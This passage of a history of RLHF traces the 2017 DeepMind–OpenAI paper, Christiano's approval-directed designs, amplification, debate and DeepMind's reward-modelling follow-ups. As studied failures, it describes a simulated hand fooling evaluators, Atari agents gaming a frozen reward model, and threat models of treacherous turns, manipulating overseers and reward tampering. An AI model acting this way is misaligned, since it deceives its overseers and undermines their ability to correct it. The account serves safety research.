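The reward model had correctly learned what the evaluators preferred to see, but the evaluators were mistaken about what they saw. More comparisons would not have helped, because people would have kept approving of the same trick. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could estimate depth. That worked because someone had noticed the false grasp and knew what information the evaluators lacked. In the same post, OpenAI drew the general lesson that the system can be only as good as the evaluator's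 sense of what correct behaviour looks like.

### What was new

Little in the algorithm was new in principle. The researchers wrote that they followed the same basic approach as Akrour and colleagues, and that their way of asking for feedback on clips closely followed Wilson and colleagues. Two of the three conference reviewers criticized the paper for this. One called the method a trivial extension of earlier work, and the other found the contribution rather incremental. The third recommended acceptance and expected the paper to get a lot of attention.

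Christiano and colleagues described their key contribution as scale. Akrour and colleagues had worked with systems that had at most four degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move. The 2017 experiments used robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and games that the agent saw only as pixels, and a neural network had to find the relevant features itself. Unlike Wilson and colleagues, Christiano's team compared clips that began in different situations and collected answers from real people, most of whom did not know how the system worked.

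Using short clips made it practical to collect many human comparisons. According to the preprint, the experiments used about a hundred times as many comparisons as those of Akrour and colleagues, who had asked for judgements of whole runs, but less than ten times as much human time. A deep network needed several hundred comparisons for simple robots and several thousand for Atari games, and it failed on some of the games.

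The method was also fairly simple to build on. Rahtz got it working on Pong and Enduro without the ensemble, the correction for random answers or the gradual reduction in questions. In August 2017 OpenAI released RL-Teacher, an open-source version with a reward model that other researchers could connect to their own agents, as well as a web page for giving feedback. According to OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback*, the whole system apart from the agents took less than 1,000 lines of code.

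## What DeepMind and OpenAI each contributed

Six people wrote the 2017 paper, three at each laboratory. Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown worked on it at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, worked on it at DeepMind. The conference version lists Brown under Google Brain, another of Google's research groups, with a footnote saying that he did the work while at OpenAI. Google also owned DeepMind, so a reader who misses the footnote will count four Google authors and two from OpenAI. The preprint gives Brown a private email address and no laboratory. DeepMind's announcement lists him at OpenAI, and Amodei spoke of "Tom Brown here" in an interview at OpenAI's office with Robert Wiblin (2017), *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*.

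The author order is Christiano, Leike, Brown, Martic, Legg, Amodei. In machine learning, the first author usually did most of the work and the last is usually a senior researcher who supervised it. By that convention, Christiano led the project and Amodei supervised it, but this is weak evidence, and the paper contains no statement of who designed the algorithm, wrote the code or ran which experiments.

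The algorithms and software also came from people at both laboratories. Christiano and colleagues credited A2C, the learning algorithm for the Atari games, to a 2016 paper from a group mostly at DeepMind, and they used the same seven games as DeepMind's first Atari paper of 2013. John Schulman, who was at OpenAI by the time of the experiments, had worked with others to develop TRPO, the algorithm for the robots. The experiments used OpenAI Gym, a toolkit that gives learning programs a standard connection to games and simulators. But all of this was public, so either laboratory could have used it without the other.

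### Two safety teams

OpenAI was about 18 months old in the summer of 2017, a nonprofit with around 55 staff. Amodei had joined in July 2016, just after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out. Christiano, one of his co-authors on that paper, finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and then went to OpenAI, according to Filan (2021), who interviewed him for a podcast. He must have started early in the year, because Open Philanthropy listed both men as OpenAI researchers in *OpenAI general support* (2017), a March page explaining a $30 million grant. The foundation also disclosed that they advised it and shared a house with its director, which is a reason to discount its praise of OpenAI but hardly affects the date.

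In July, Amodei told Wiblin that the safety team consisted of himself and Christiano, with a third person due in a few weeks. He didn't count Brown, who therefore probably worked on the paper from elsewhere in OpenAI. Amodei said that most of his colleagues thought safety worth considering, but that many doubted anyone could do useful technical work on it yet. He wanted the paper to change their minds. Some accepted it as an example of safety research, while others saw it as ordinary machine learning with no obvious connection to more powerful systems.

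DeepMind had its own technical safety team, and Leike had recently arrived there. He finished his doctorate in 2016 on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that no real computer could run. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), he said he gave up theory for experiments because DeepMind's results on Atari and the board game Go had convinced him that deep RL was promising. Existing theory offered very little insight into it, but researchers could build on existing agents. Christiano made the same change at about the same time. He told TIME that theory was his natural strength, and that he spent four years on experiments largely because experimental work on alignment was so undeveloped.

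Leike had also worked on a closely related problem before the collaboration. A 2016 workshop paper he wrote with David Krueger, Owain Evans and John Salvatier studied agents that incur a penalty each time they observe their reward. Human feedback poses a similar problem because it is expensive to collect. Christiano and colleagues cited the paper when discussing how a program should ideally choose its questions. So at least one DeepMind author brought relevant ideas of his own, whoever proposed the joint project.

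It is unclear who proposed the collaboration. The two laboratories were well placed to work together because both concentrated on RL and, in Amodei's view, thought about safety in much the same way. Besides technical research, his team spent some time on what he called strategy, which included how to get AI organisations to cooperate. Wiblin summarised the purpose of the cooperation with DeepMind as sharing safety research and preventing a race to deploy technologies before anyone had shown them to be safe. A joint paper was a modest start because it required the two groups to share a method and its results but did not limit what either could build.

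In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Leike said that the two laboratories had "just started" to collaborate on technical safety. Wiblin and Harris published the interview in March 2018, but Leike was probably speaking in the second half of 2017, because Wiblin mentions that he had talked to Amodei a few months earlier. Leike added that follow-up work was under way and that he would like the laboratories to work together more closely.

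### The announcements of 12 and 13 June 2017

DeepMind announced the work on 12 June 2017, and OpenAI announced it the next day. In DeepMind's post, Leike and colleagues presented the paper as "the first results from our collaboration" and ended with a note naming all six researchers and their laboratories. They said they had worked with a competitor because safety research should be as open and collaborative as possible. They also referred readers to OpenAI's post.

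OpenAI wrote in its post that it had developed the algorithm "in collaboration with DeepMind's safety team", and named Leike, Martic and Legg. It said the two organisations planned to keep working together on topics related to long-term AI safety. OpenAI ended the post with a recruitment notice for its own safety team, in which it described the research as typical of that team's work.

These posts are the best evidence of a joint origin. They appeared within a day of each other, when everyone involved remembered the work clearly and long before RLHF had any commercial value to argue over. Both laboratories shared the credit, even though each had an interest in claiming the result for itself.

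The posts are less helpful on the division of labour. Amodei, Christiano and Alex Ray signed OpenAI's post, although Ray is not an author of the paper and Brown, who is, did not sign. Only OpenAI's post included the simulated hand that merely appeared to grasp an object, which suggests that people at OpenAI were trying the method on further tasks. It is harder to tell which lab worked on the backflip. OpenAI wrote that "we" spent two hours on a hand-made reward function for comparison, while Leike told Wiblin and Harris that "we taught a small robot to do a backflip". Both statements could be true because the project was joint.

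### How the participants remember it

Christiano has given the fullest account of how the project began. He had been writing about the approach since 2015, and he started the project when he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. At first he considered using only synthetic feedback, to show that an agent could learn from a practical amount of it. Amodei, his manager, convinced him that going straight to human feedback would be more compelling.

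If he remembers correctly, the decision to use real people goes back to a conversation at OpenAI. But he wrote this account years later, while defending his work on RLHF against critics, and it describes his own involvement. It leaves out how and when the DeepMind researchers joined. They may have joined after Christiano and Amodei had settled the plan, or may already have been discussing a similar one.

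TIME introduced Christiano as one of RLHF's principal architects and interviewed him about "the invention of RLHF", but he was more modest about its novelty. He began with his own long-standing interest in alignment, for which learning from human judgements seemed a natural early step, and with earlier work on learning reward functions from people, especially in robotics. Both came before the OpenAI project.

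MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, says in its biography *Jan Leike* that he "prototyped reinforcement learning from human feedback" at DeepMind, and Leike has used the same words about himself. This could equally mean that DeepMind had a working version before the collaboration or that he helped build the system in the 2017 paper, which was itself a prototype.

The second reading fits better with how Leike talked about his work before the method became famous. In 2019 he told the Future of Life Institute that "we've been building prototypes for reward modeling for a number of years now". He then described a failure in the Atari game Hero, which was not among the seven Atari games in the 2017 joint paper. He was evidently using "prototypes" for a series of experimental systems, which would naturally include the one in that paper. DeepMind could have built an earlier version,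 but it would have to date from the short period between the end of his doctorate and June 2017, and none of these accounts mentions one.

Neither Leike nor Amodei claimed the project for his own laboratory while it was still recent. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that DeepMind had released the paper "together with OpenAI". Amodei, in his interview with Wiblin, once mentioned the paper "that Paul and I wrote", but later in the interview he listed all the authors and said which of them were at DeepMind. The phrase was probably shorthand, since he was talking about his team's efforts to persuade colleagues at OpenAI.

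Most likely, Christiano and Amodei decided on the project at OpenAI in early 2017, and researchers at both laboratories then built and tested the system over a few months. Christiano's place as first author and his specific memory of the argument over synthetic feedback support this. The case is weaker than it looks, because there is no equally detailed account from DeepMind to compare with his. None of the participants quoted here says who wrote the first working code. OpenAI released its open-source version in August 2017, two months after the paper, so that version can't show who did either.

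DeepMind and OpenAI therefore developed RLHF together, and OpenAI did more than adopt it. Three of the paper's six authors were from DeepMind, and all six thanked both laboratories in the acknowledgements for encouraging the collaboration.

### From "human preferences" to RLHF

The name RLHF does not appear in these early sources. The titles of the paper and OpenAI's post include "human preferences", while DeepMind's headline has "human feedback". Christiano and colleagues came very close to the later name in the preprint, with "reinforcement learning from actual human feedback", but they were describing experiments by other groups, including Knox and Stone's TAMER, whose algorithms they considered less similar to their own. At that time the phrase was an ordinary description of any system that learned by RL from a person's responses.

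DeepMind's researchers came to call the approach "reward modeling", the name Leike was using by 2019, when he led a team there that was trying to extend it. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a language model that came before ChatGPT, used the full phrase "reinforcement learning from human feedback". Leike's term emphasises the learned reward, while the later one emphasises the people who supply the feedback. It is not clear who first shortened the later term to RLHF, but by the time of Christiano's interview with TIME the abbreviation was standard enough for the magazine to apply it to the 2017 work.

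Leike's biography credits him with prototyping "reinforcement learning from human feedback", but that wording comes from a later period and doesn't show what he was building in 2016 or 2017. Taken literally, the phrase would also cover TAMER, which is nine years older than the joint paper. A claim about who invented RLHF makes sense only if the term is limited to deep RL on a reward model that a neural network learns from human comparisons.

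### Rivals against the robot apocalypse

Press coverage in 2017 focused more on the partnership than on the algorithm. Wired's headline was "Two Giants of AI Team Up to Head Off the Robot Apocalypse", and Patel, in *Google and Elon Musk's Open A.I. Tag-Team Against an A.I. Rebellion*, wrote on the website Inverse that the study was about how to keep autonomous systems from rebelling. TechRadar's *Teaching machines not to cheat is the latest project of Google DeepMind* had the phrase "fewer Skynets" in its subheading, a reference to the murderous computer network in the Terminator films. All three articles presented the work as a joint effort, although they usually described OpenAI as Elon Musk's organisation and DeepMind as Google's.

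Amodei had been trying to separate AI safety from the idea of machines turning on their makers. He told Wiblin that many machine-learning researchers wrongly thought AI safety was about that, or worried that talking about safety would encourage such fears. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was partly a response to them. He made a similar point to Wired. Axios, summarizing the Wired story, quoted him as saying that the best course was to study "the relatively mundane things that go wrong in AI systems today".

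Some press coverage described the method imprecisely. TechRadar reported that people had to add "constraints upon constraints" to make a system handle a task as expected, but the contractors only compared clips of the agent's behavior. Axios was closer, but said they rated the agent's performance.

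## Why the researchers thought it promising for alignment

Christiano first argued for AI systems that act on human approval in December 2014, two and a half years before the joint paper. He and his later co-authors had much more capable systems in mind than a simulated robot doing backflips. They thought that people could judge behaviour they had no way to specify, that a reward model would make it practical to train on this judgement, and that people could keep correcting a system while it learned. They also wanted a method that they could try on the systems of the time and that more ambitious methods could build on.

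### Christiano's posts on approval

In his 2014 essay, Christiano imagined a person called Hugh and an AI system called Arthur. Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each action if he considered it at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. Christiano contrasted this with giving Arthur a goal. A system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the fault, because its owner would otherwise fix it. He thought a system acting on approval would fail more gently. If Hugh were apathetic and rated actions superficially, for instance, Arthur would behave half-heartedly rather than pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values. Hugh also wouldn't have to decide in advance what Arthur should do in unforeseen situations.

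This safeguard limits Arthur to actions that look good to both him and his overseer, so he can do no better than the less able of the two. Christiano proposed starting with a simple system and an ordinary human overseer, then improving both together.

Hugh's ratings also have to reflect how much worse one action is than another. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur crosses. To prevent this, Hugh has to rate driving onto a collapsing bridge far lower than taking an unnecessary detour.

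At first Christiano doubted that people could build approval-directed systems by searching through many possible agents and selecting them by their behaviour, with little insight into how they work inside. By 2016 he had changed his mind and added a note to the essay saying so. He now thought that such a search, or the gradual adjustment used to train neural networks, could probably produce them. This made his proposal relevant to existing deep learning.

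A follow-up post described a system that carries out most of its actions without review, but occasionally submits a description of one to a human operator, who scores it from −1 to 1. Training favours the actions that would score highest if the operator reviewed them. Christiano emphasised that someone could write this program immediately, which he considered unusual among proposals meant to keep working as AI became more capable. In *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, an essay on the website Arbital, he recommended that plans for controlling AI assume only that people can train systems on tasks where they can give feedback on performance, and that they avoid strong assumptions about how a system represents the world internally.

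The agents in the 2017 paper learned to maximise the total predicted reward over many future steps, whereas Arthur considers only how Hugh would rate his next action. Knox and Stone's TAMER was closer to the 2014 design in this respect. The early argument for gentle failure doesn't fully carry over to RLHF, because an agent trained on future reward can learn to steer towards situations that its reward model overrates.

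### Recognising good behaviour

Christiano and colleagues began their 2017 case for the method with the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. A programmer would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings. When OpenAI announced the work, it described removing the need to write such definitions as a step towards safe AI.

Leike gave the same reason in his interview with Wiblin and Harris, saying that ranking clips by how much they resemble a backflip is much easier than doing a backflip. He was also thinking about what objective people should give artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He described the project as a small step towards learning what people value, or what the buyer of a household robot would want it to do, from feedback that people can give without knowing RL.

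In another Arbital essay, *Efficient feedback*, Christiano had made a more detailed case against relying on demonstrations. His example was a system that answers questions in ordinary language, which would usually be trained to imitate answers written by people. This training gives no credit to a good answer that differs from the human one, unless the designers add some measure of similarity. It also pushes the system to answer as a person would, even when it would do better to use plain, mechanical language, admit that it doesn't know some everyday fact, or give an answer clearly marked as incomplete. And a system that imitates people can't learn to outperform them on questions it finds easy. If people score the system's own answers instead, they can reward all of these things.

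This argument assumes that people can recognise a good answer. An article by the Future of Life Institute about Christiano's work uses chess to show where the assumption fails. A person who hasn't mastered the game may criticise a computer's move and only later realise that it was right. In a 2018 interview, Christiano described an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument no one can follow. People can either approve the design and see whether it works, or reject everything they don't understand and give up much of what the AI could do for them.

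A capable system might also learn to influence its judge. When a forum republished the 2014 essay in November 2018, one reader objected that a search for the action Hugh would most approve of would find a sequence that brainwashed him into approving. The reply was that this happens only if the search covers whole sequences of actions. A search over single actions would look for ones Hugh approves of, though he could still be wrong about them. The reply doesn't help RLHF much, because an RLHF agent learns to increase its total reward over a sequence. Even without any ability to persuade, the simulated hand had already misled its evaluators in 2017 by only appearing to grasp an object.

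### Amplification and debate

To address this problem, Christiano proposed giving the judge help from AI. A few months before the joint paper, his January 2017 slides, *Scalable AI control*, outlined how this could work (Christiano, 2017). An expert first trains a weak agent, using demonstrations or feedback. The expert and the agent then work together, taking more time, to make better decisions. Those decisions guide the training of a stronger agent, and the process repeats. This approach became known as iterated amplification. In the version Christiano described in 2018, the person uses several copies of the current system to help judge that system as it learns.

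In the accelerator case, an engineer who can't assess the whole design alone could divide the work among copies of a system she has already trained. She could ask one copy whether the magnets are strong enough to steer the beam, another whether the cooling is adequate, and a third whether the first two answers are consistent. Each question is small enough for the system to answer, and she can use the answers together to judge the design. The new system then learns to produce designs that pass this kind of review.

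The method works only if the person and her assistants remain better judges than the system they are training, and their combined judgement still reflects what she wants. If extra assistants stop improving the judgement at some level of ability, progress stops there. A fault she misses in one round also becomes part of the help she relies on in the next. Christiano listed both conditions in the slides under "Many problems to solve", along with making the learning itself robust. He was presenting a research programme and had no working system.

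Debate is another way of using AI to help the judge. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, proposed it in 2018 with Christiano and Amodei. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person decides which made the better case. Training rewards the winner, so each system has a reason to expose mistakes in the other's argument.

Suppose one system recommends giving up the queen in a chess game, and a weak player has to judge whether that is wise. The opposing system gives a reply meant to refute the move. The first system answers with its next move, and they continue until they reach a position that even a weak player can assess. The judge has to follow only one line of play instead of the enormous number that a strong player would have to consider. The researchers hoped that honest arguments would win because a false claim contains a flaw that the opponent can point out. But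 if people are easier to persuade than to inform, training will favour the more persuasive system, whether or not it is right.

Christiano's follow-up post on approval already contained a similar idea. The operator could have other AI systems look for faults in a proposed action, and a rebuttal from one of them could expose an attempt to deceive the operator.

Amplification and debate both require a system to learn from judgements that are slow and expensive to obtain, perhaps more so than simple comparisons, because the judge first has to consult assistants or follow an argument. In *Efficient feedback*, Christiano wrote that several approaches to AI control, as he then called alignment, needed a great deal of human interaction. Years later he recalled that in 2017 OpenAI had no way to build anything more advanced than RLHF, because every such method involved learning from expensive feedback.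 He had planned a first prototype of amplification for around the end of 2018, which turned out to be far too optimistic. DeepMind's later proposal for recursive reward modelling also relied on AI-assisted human judgement.

The essay supports his recollection on the main point. He already saw cheaper feedback as groundwork for more ambitious methods before the 2017 experiments.

### Why the cost mattered for safety

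Image classifiers can all learn from the same set of labelled pictures, so researchers pay for the labels once. Feedback on behaviour is harder to reuse, because different algorithms give different answers or get into different situations, and even a single system changes what it does as it learns. People may therefore have to provide new judgements for each system, and throughout its training.

In *Efficient feedback*, Christiano proposed training an evaluator to predict people's ratings while the system learned from the evaluator, which is the central idea of the 2017 method. He considered both absolute scores and comparisons, and saw an advantage in comparisons because judges should become stricter as a system improves. People would have to keep adjusting their scores to allow for this, but they can compare two good answers in the same way as two poor ones. The Arbital version is undated,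 but it presents the evaluator as a proposal for future research, so he must have written the essay before the 2017 experiments.

Efficiency mattered for safety because of competition between developers. For every kind of AI that worked well, Christiano wanted to find an aligned version that was nearly as efficient, so that developers could use it without losing much. If aligned systems remained much less efficient, developers would have an incentive to skimp on alignment, and unaligned systems would gain influence. That would leave a legal and political problem, whose difficulty would depend on how far the aligned systems lagged behind. In 2018 he said that competitive pressure was in some sense the only reason there was a problem at all, because without it people could take as much time as they needed.

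The experiments were encouraging by this standard. Christiano and colleagues estimated that they had reduced human interaction by a factor of roughly a thousand.

Christiano later recalled that, before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he spoke to and many alignment researchers thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human evaluations, so they took little interest in the deeper problems with this approach, such as what happens when people misjudge the results. This is one person's memory of private conversations, but it is consistent with documents from the time. The essay describes the expense as a serious obstacle to research, and the 2017 paper calls direct human reward for deep RL "prohibitively expensive".

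The experiments answered this practical objection only for behaviour that people can judge in a few seconds. The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) pointed out that tasks such as cooking a meal or sending emails would need more feedback, which could be expensive. A reward model reduces the number of judgements people must make, but it doesn't make each one quicker. If an expert needs a week to assess an accelerator design, a few thousand comparisons would take decades of work. Amplification and debate were meant to help with this too, by breaking a hard judgement into easier ones.

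### Correcting a system while it learns

In DeepMind's announcement, Leike and colleagues wrote that a person can notice and correct unwanted behaviour because the system keeps collecting comparisons during training. They called this "a crucial part of any safety system". With a reward function written in advance, someone would have to stop the training and rewrite the function to make such a correction. Christiano had made a similar point in 2014, when he argued that using approval would avoid locking in a designer's early mistakes.

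The researchers knew that this depended on asking for feedback at the right moments. One agent had settled into endless Pong rallies after the feedback stopped. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that neural networks are poor at recognising when a situation is unlike anything in their training, and give a confident answer anyway. Wiblin asked whether the system could detect that it was scoring unfamiliar behaviour. Leike thought adding a detector for unusual inputs might be worth trying, but his team had not tried it, and he was unsure how well such detectors worked. He also listed three open questions: how much feedback a system needs, whether people can give less of it over time, and which parts of its behaviour the system should ask about.

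Continuing feedback was a good way to correct reward models that drift out of date, but only where the mistakes that revealed the drift were tolerable. In a video game, a late correction wastes only some computing time, but outside a simulator, an agent that tries something unfamiliar may do damage before anyone sees the clip. Leike mentioned safe exploration, which means learning about an environment without taking irreversible actions, as a separate problem that still needed work.

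A more serious objection is that a system might behave well only until it is able to do harm, which safety researchers call a treacherous turn. People would see good behaviour during training and reward it, so their feedback would give them no warning. Once the system starts doing harm, it may be too late to correct it.

Christiano considered one form of this problem in 2014. If Hugh accidentally specified the wrong overseer, Arthur might have a motive to deceive him. Christiano didn't think this was a big deal, because a failed attempt to specify Hugh would probably produce something harmless rather than another intelligence with its own aims. But he added that a system that learned from examples what Hugh approves of seemed particularly likely to have problems, and a reward model learns this way.

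In the follow-up post, Christiano distinguished manipulation that people can recover from and manipulation they can't. If one AI system tries to deceive the operator, another may be able to expose it. If the system threatens the operator or takes over the hardware that records the scores, the operator may register approval before consulting anyone. He wrote that it was unclear how well his proposal would withstand such attacks from systems much more intelligent than their users.

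He gives the danger more weight in his later account, where he says he has believed since 2015 that simple versions of the approach would run into difficulties and might not work at all, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a treacherous turn could cause harm too quickly for people to respond. He was less worried in the 2014 essay, but it dealt with a narrower case, and he may have changed his mind soon afterwards. He remained unsure whether either difficulty would make the approach fail before AI had transformed society, including alignment research.

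One remedy that interested him was adversarial training, in which people or other AI systems look for situations where a system would misbehave and train it on those. This could help with unfamiliar situations in general, but it is less certain to catch a system that can tell a test from a real opportunity. The 2017 agents were far too simple to wait for an opportunity, so their good behaviour is no evidence either way.

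### Building the basic version first

All of these objections concerned future systems, and the researchers disagreed with some of their critics about how to study such problems. In his follow-up post, Christiano argued that many of the long-term problems might appear as practical difficulties in systems people could already build. He expected that making even a crude version work would take a lot of effort and probably change the design beyond recognition, but would reveal a lot about the approach's prospects. He also thought mainstream AI researchers would be unlikely to take up more abstract alignment work unless they were convinced that the simpler methods would not work for more capable AI.

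In line with this, Amodei advised studying the mundane failures of existing systems, Axios reported. According to *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, a blog report of a discussion held after the paper came out, he wanted research on goals and rewards to keep up with the rest of machine learning, and the paper was only a step in that direction.

Christiano set out the argument most fully after the release of ChatGPT, while defending his earlier work. He wrote that it is hard to make progress on the more difficult alignment problems without first implementing basic solutions. Few people will be persuaded that RLHF fails to solve some speculative problem if no one has built RLHF or observed the problem. Researchers can predict failures by reasoning, but they learn more by building and studying the system. Practical experience also makes complicated schemes more realistic. He thought some proposals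 that critics dismissed as too complicated were not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the human judges.

The 2017 experiments gave this argument some early support. The false grasp was a small, real case of misled evaluators that the researchers could study and fix. But the method had reproduced only the problems that simple agents can have. Christiano also did not regard every improvement to RLHF as progress on alignment, and he wrote in the same account that such work needs an argument that it addresses important failures.

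Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has worked on the risks of advanced AI since before deep learning became dominant, doubted the approach more fundamentally. In 2018 MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to identify where he and Christiano disagreed. He thought Christiano expected existing machine-learning methods, given far more computing power, to produce systems with no harmful motives of their own. Yudkowsky expected such training to go badly wrong in many ways before anyone got it under control, if anyone ever did.

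He also doubted that corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it, has a simple core that researchers could find by selecting for it in small steps. Amplification depends on such steps. Each new system is only slightly more capable than the last, and its overseers have to check that it is still willing to accept correction. If a way of thinking can look corrigible over every small increase in ability and still fail over a large one, these checks will not reveal the problem. More comparisons would not solve it either, since they only show how the system behaves in the situations people have judged.

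Others held that alignment would require a deep understanding of intelligence, and so would be infeasible for what Christiano called prosaic AI, meaning advanced systems built with methods much like the existing ones. He replied that no one had grounds to be confident of this. If it was true, he argued, strong evidence for it would still be valuable, because it could persuade developers to change their priorities or to agree not to build systems that were too powerful. Experiments with RLHF could therefore be useful even if the method eventually failed. This argument is a persuasive reason to do the research, though a weaker one to expect the method to work. It also depends on evidence of failure arriving while developers can still act on it.

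The disagreement was partly about how quickly AI would advance. In an interview with Filan in December 2021, Christiano guessed that one to five years would pass between AI that doubled human productivity and AI that made human labour essentially obsolete. He thought Yudkowsky would see a good chance that it took only a month. Several years would give people time to observe failures in systems close to human ability, and to use those systems to help oversee their successors. With only a month, people would have to rely largely on what they had learned from much weaker AI.

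## DeepMind's further work, 2018 to 2022

The first follow-up to the joint paper also used Atari games. DeepMind's researchers then described how the method might extend to tasks that people cannot judge without help, and by 2022 they were training language models on human judgements.

### Demonstrations and comparisons in nine games

DeepMind and OpenAI continued to collaborate after the 2017 paper. Ibarz and colleagues, four researchers at DeepMind and two at OpenAI (Irving and Amodei), wanted to fix two weaknesses of learning from comparisons alone. An agent that explores at random produces similar clips, so a person has little to choose between. Each comparison also carries little information, so one person conveys only a few hundred bits an hour.

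Their agent therefore began by imitating recordings of an expert game tester, using between three and nine episodes per game. It then played the game while an annotator compared clips of its play. As before, a reward model was trained on the annotator's choices, and the agent practised for the predicted reward. During this practice, an extra term in the agent's training loss kept the expert's actions rated above the alternatives. In some runs the program also added comparisons automatically, pairing a clip of the agent's early play with a clip of the expert's and marking the expert's as better.

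Six of the nine games came from the 2017 experiments. The researchers added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because these games are hard to explore, and an agent without demonstrations rarely reaches anything worth rewarding. Each run used between about 1,100 and 6,800 comparisons, which in most runs came from a program with access to the game's score.

Training on both demonstrations and comparisons beat pure imitation in every game except Private Eye. The paper's abstract gives a lower count, seven games, which seems to refer to runs with about 1,000 comparisons. On Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent made no progress from comparisons alone. On Qbert, 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations did better than 6,800 without them. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

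The table shows average scores in five of the games. The comparisons here were synthetic and included those the program had made from the demonstrations.

| Game | The expert | Agent with demonstrations and comparisons | Agent with demonstrations and the true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
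| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |

Ibarz and colleagues claimed superhuman play only on Enduro and Pong. They measured this against one game tester, who on average lost at Pong and was so weak at Enduro that the demonstrations held the agent back.

Human annotators did clearly worse than the program on Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and better only on BeamRider. Some of their judgements were reasonable for individual clips but together taught the agent a poor goal. On Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score ignores deaths, and the agent became passive. To encourage exploration, annotators also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, but this created what the researchers called "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

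### A reward model that stops learning

Ibarz and colleagues also trained new agents on the frozen reward model from the best run of each game, a test similar to the one McKinney and colleagues later used. The new agents did not do significantly better than the original ones in any game, even though a finished reward model should make the task easier by giving a good signal from the start. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed.

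Leike described one of the loopholes to the Future of Life Institute. In Hero, the player earns points by shooting spiders with a laser. The agent stood close to a spider, began to shoot and then turned round, so the shot went the other way. The reward model gave it credit because a hit seemed about to happen. The spider survived, so the agent could do the same again.

Hero's reward model had looked sound in an ordinary check because its predicted reward tracked the game score well over stretches of 1,000 steps. It was less precise over 25 steps, and Ibarz and colleagues thought an agent could exploit this in games where the timing of a reward matters. A good overall match with the true goal therefore did not show that a reward model was safe to optimise.

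Reward hacking persisted only when the reward model was frozen. When annotators kept comparing clips, scores sometimes fell temporarily while the predicted reward rose, but the annotators could mark down a trick once the agent used it often. Ibarz and colleagues concluded that continuing feedback was effective against reward hacking in Atari games, where tricks are easy to spot because anyone watching the clip can see the laser miss.

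### The agent alignment problem

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, published the same month, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) asked what it would take to use the method outside games. All six worked at DeepMind, Krueger as an intern. They pointed out that real tasks, from answering emails to running a business, have no score, so the goal has to come from the user's intentions. The resulting problem, which they called the agent alignment problem, is how to create agents that behave as their users intend.

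A solution must still allow an agent to surprise people. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, turned a game against the champion Lee Sedol in its favor with a move that no human would have recommended. The CoastRunners boat also did something no human would have done, but AlphaGo's move served what people wanted from the task and the boat's behavior did not. A reward function has to capture that difference.

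Leike and colleagues limited the problem to one agent and one user. They left aside whose preferences should count and how to combine different people's preferences. Their approach, reward modelling, separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. Developers can then examine the goal apart from the behaviour, and switch to a more capable RL agent when one becomes available. The researchers also wanted the approach to keep working for agents that outperform people. Like Christiano, they wanted it to be competitive with other ways of training.

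The proposal rests on two assumptions. One is that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues argued that most people can learn what others want, and that neural networks had already learned concepts that are hard to define, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. They also gave a short proof that a suitable reward function exists whenever acceptable behaviour is possible. The function rewards the agent only if its whole history belongs to the set of acceptable histories. They recognised that this establishes very little, because a neural network still has to be able to represent such a function and learn it from a realistic amount of data.

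The other assumption is that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Similarly, in computer science, finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take exponentially long with known methods, but checking a proposed trip is quick. Yes-or-no questions are an exception, because judging whether a bare "yes" is correct is no easier than working out the answer. Leike and colleagues thought judging would be easier again if the user also asked for an explanation. But the parallel holds only if the checker makes no mistakes, and people had already misjudged the behaviour of OpenAI's simulated hand.

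### Five obstacles

Leike and colleagues named five challenges that could each stop the method from scaling. The most basic was the amount of feedback. They suggested using existing material, and estimated that annotating every film longer than 40 minutes in the Internet Movie Database, some 500,000 hours in all, would cost about $50 million.

The reward model must also be accurate in situations the agent has never encountered, as the endless Pong rallies had shown. Leike and colleagues knew of no principled way to ensure this, and methods for estimating a network's uncertainty were not yet reliable enough for a system to use them to decide when to ask a person for help.

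Leike and colleagues divided reward hacking into gaming, which exploits an error in the reward model, and tampering, which interferes with the process that computes the reward. For example, an agent could in theory tamper with its reward in *Super Mario World* by programming itself a higher score, because the game allows a player to run arbitrary code from inside it. They considered the known examples of tampering somewhat contrived, but wrote that gaming was possibly the greatest weakness of reward modelling.

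Some outcomes are too harmful to allow even once, such as a personal assistant sending certain emails or a cooking robot using a poisonous ingredient. People would therefore have to give feedback on such outcomes before they occur, perhaps in ordinary language. An agent that plans ahead could then use the reward model to reject a bad action before taking it. The researchers also considered blocking dangerous actions, because an agent may accept a large penalty if it expects a larger reward afterwards.

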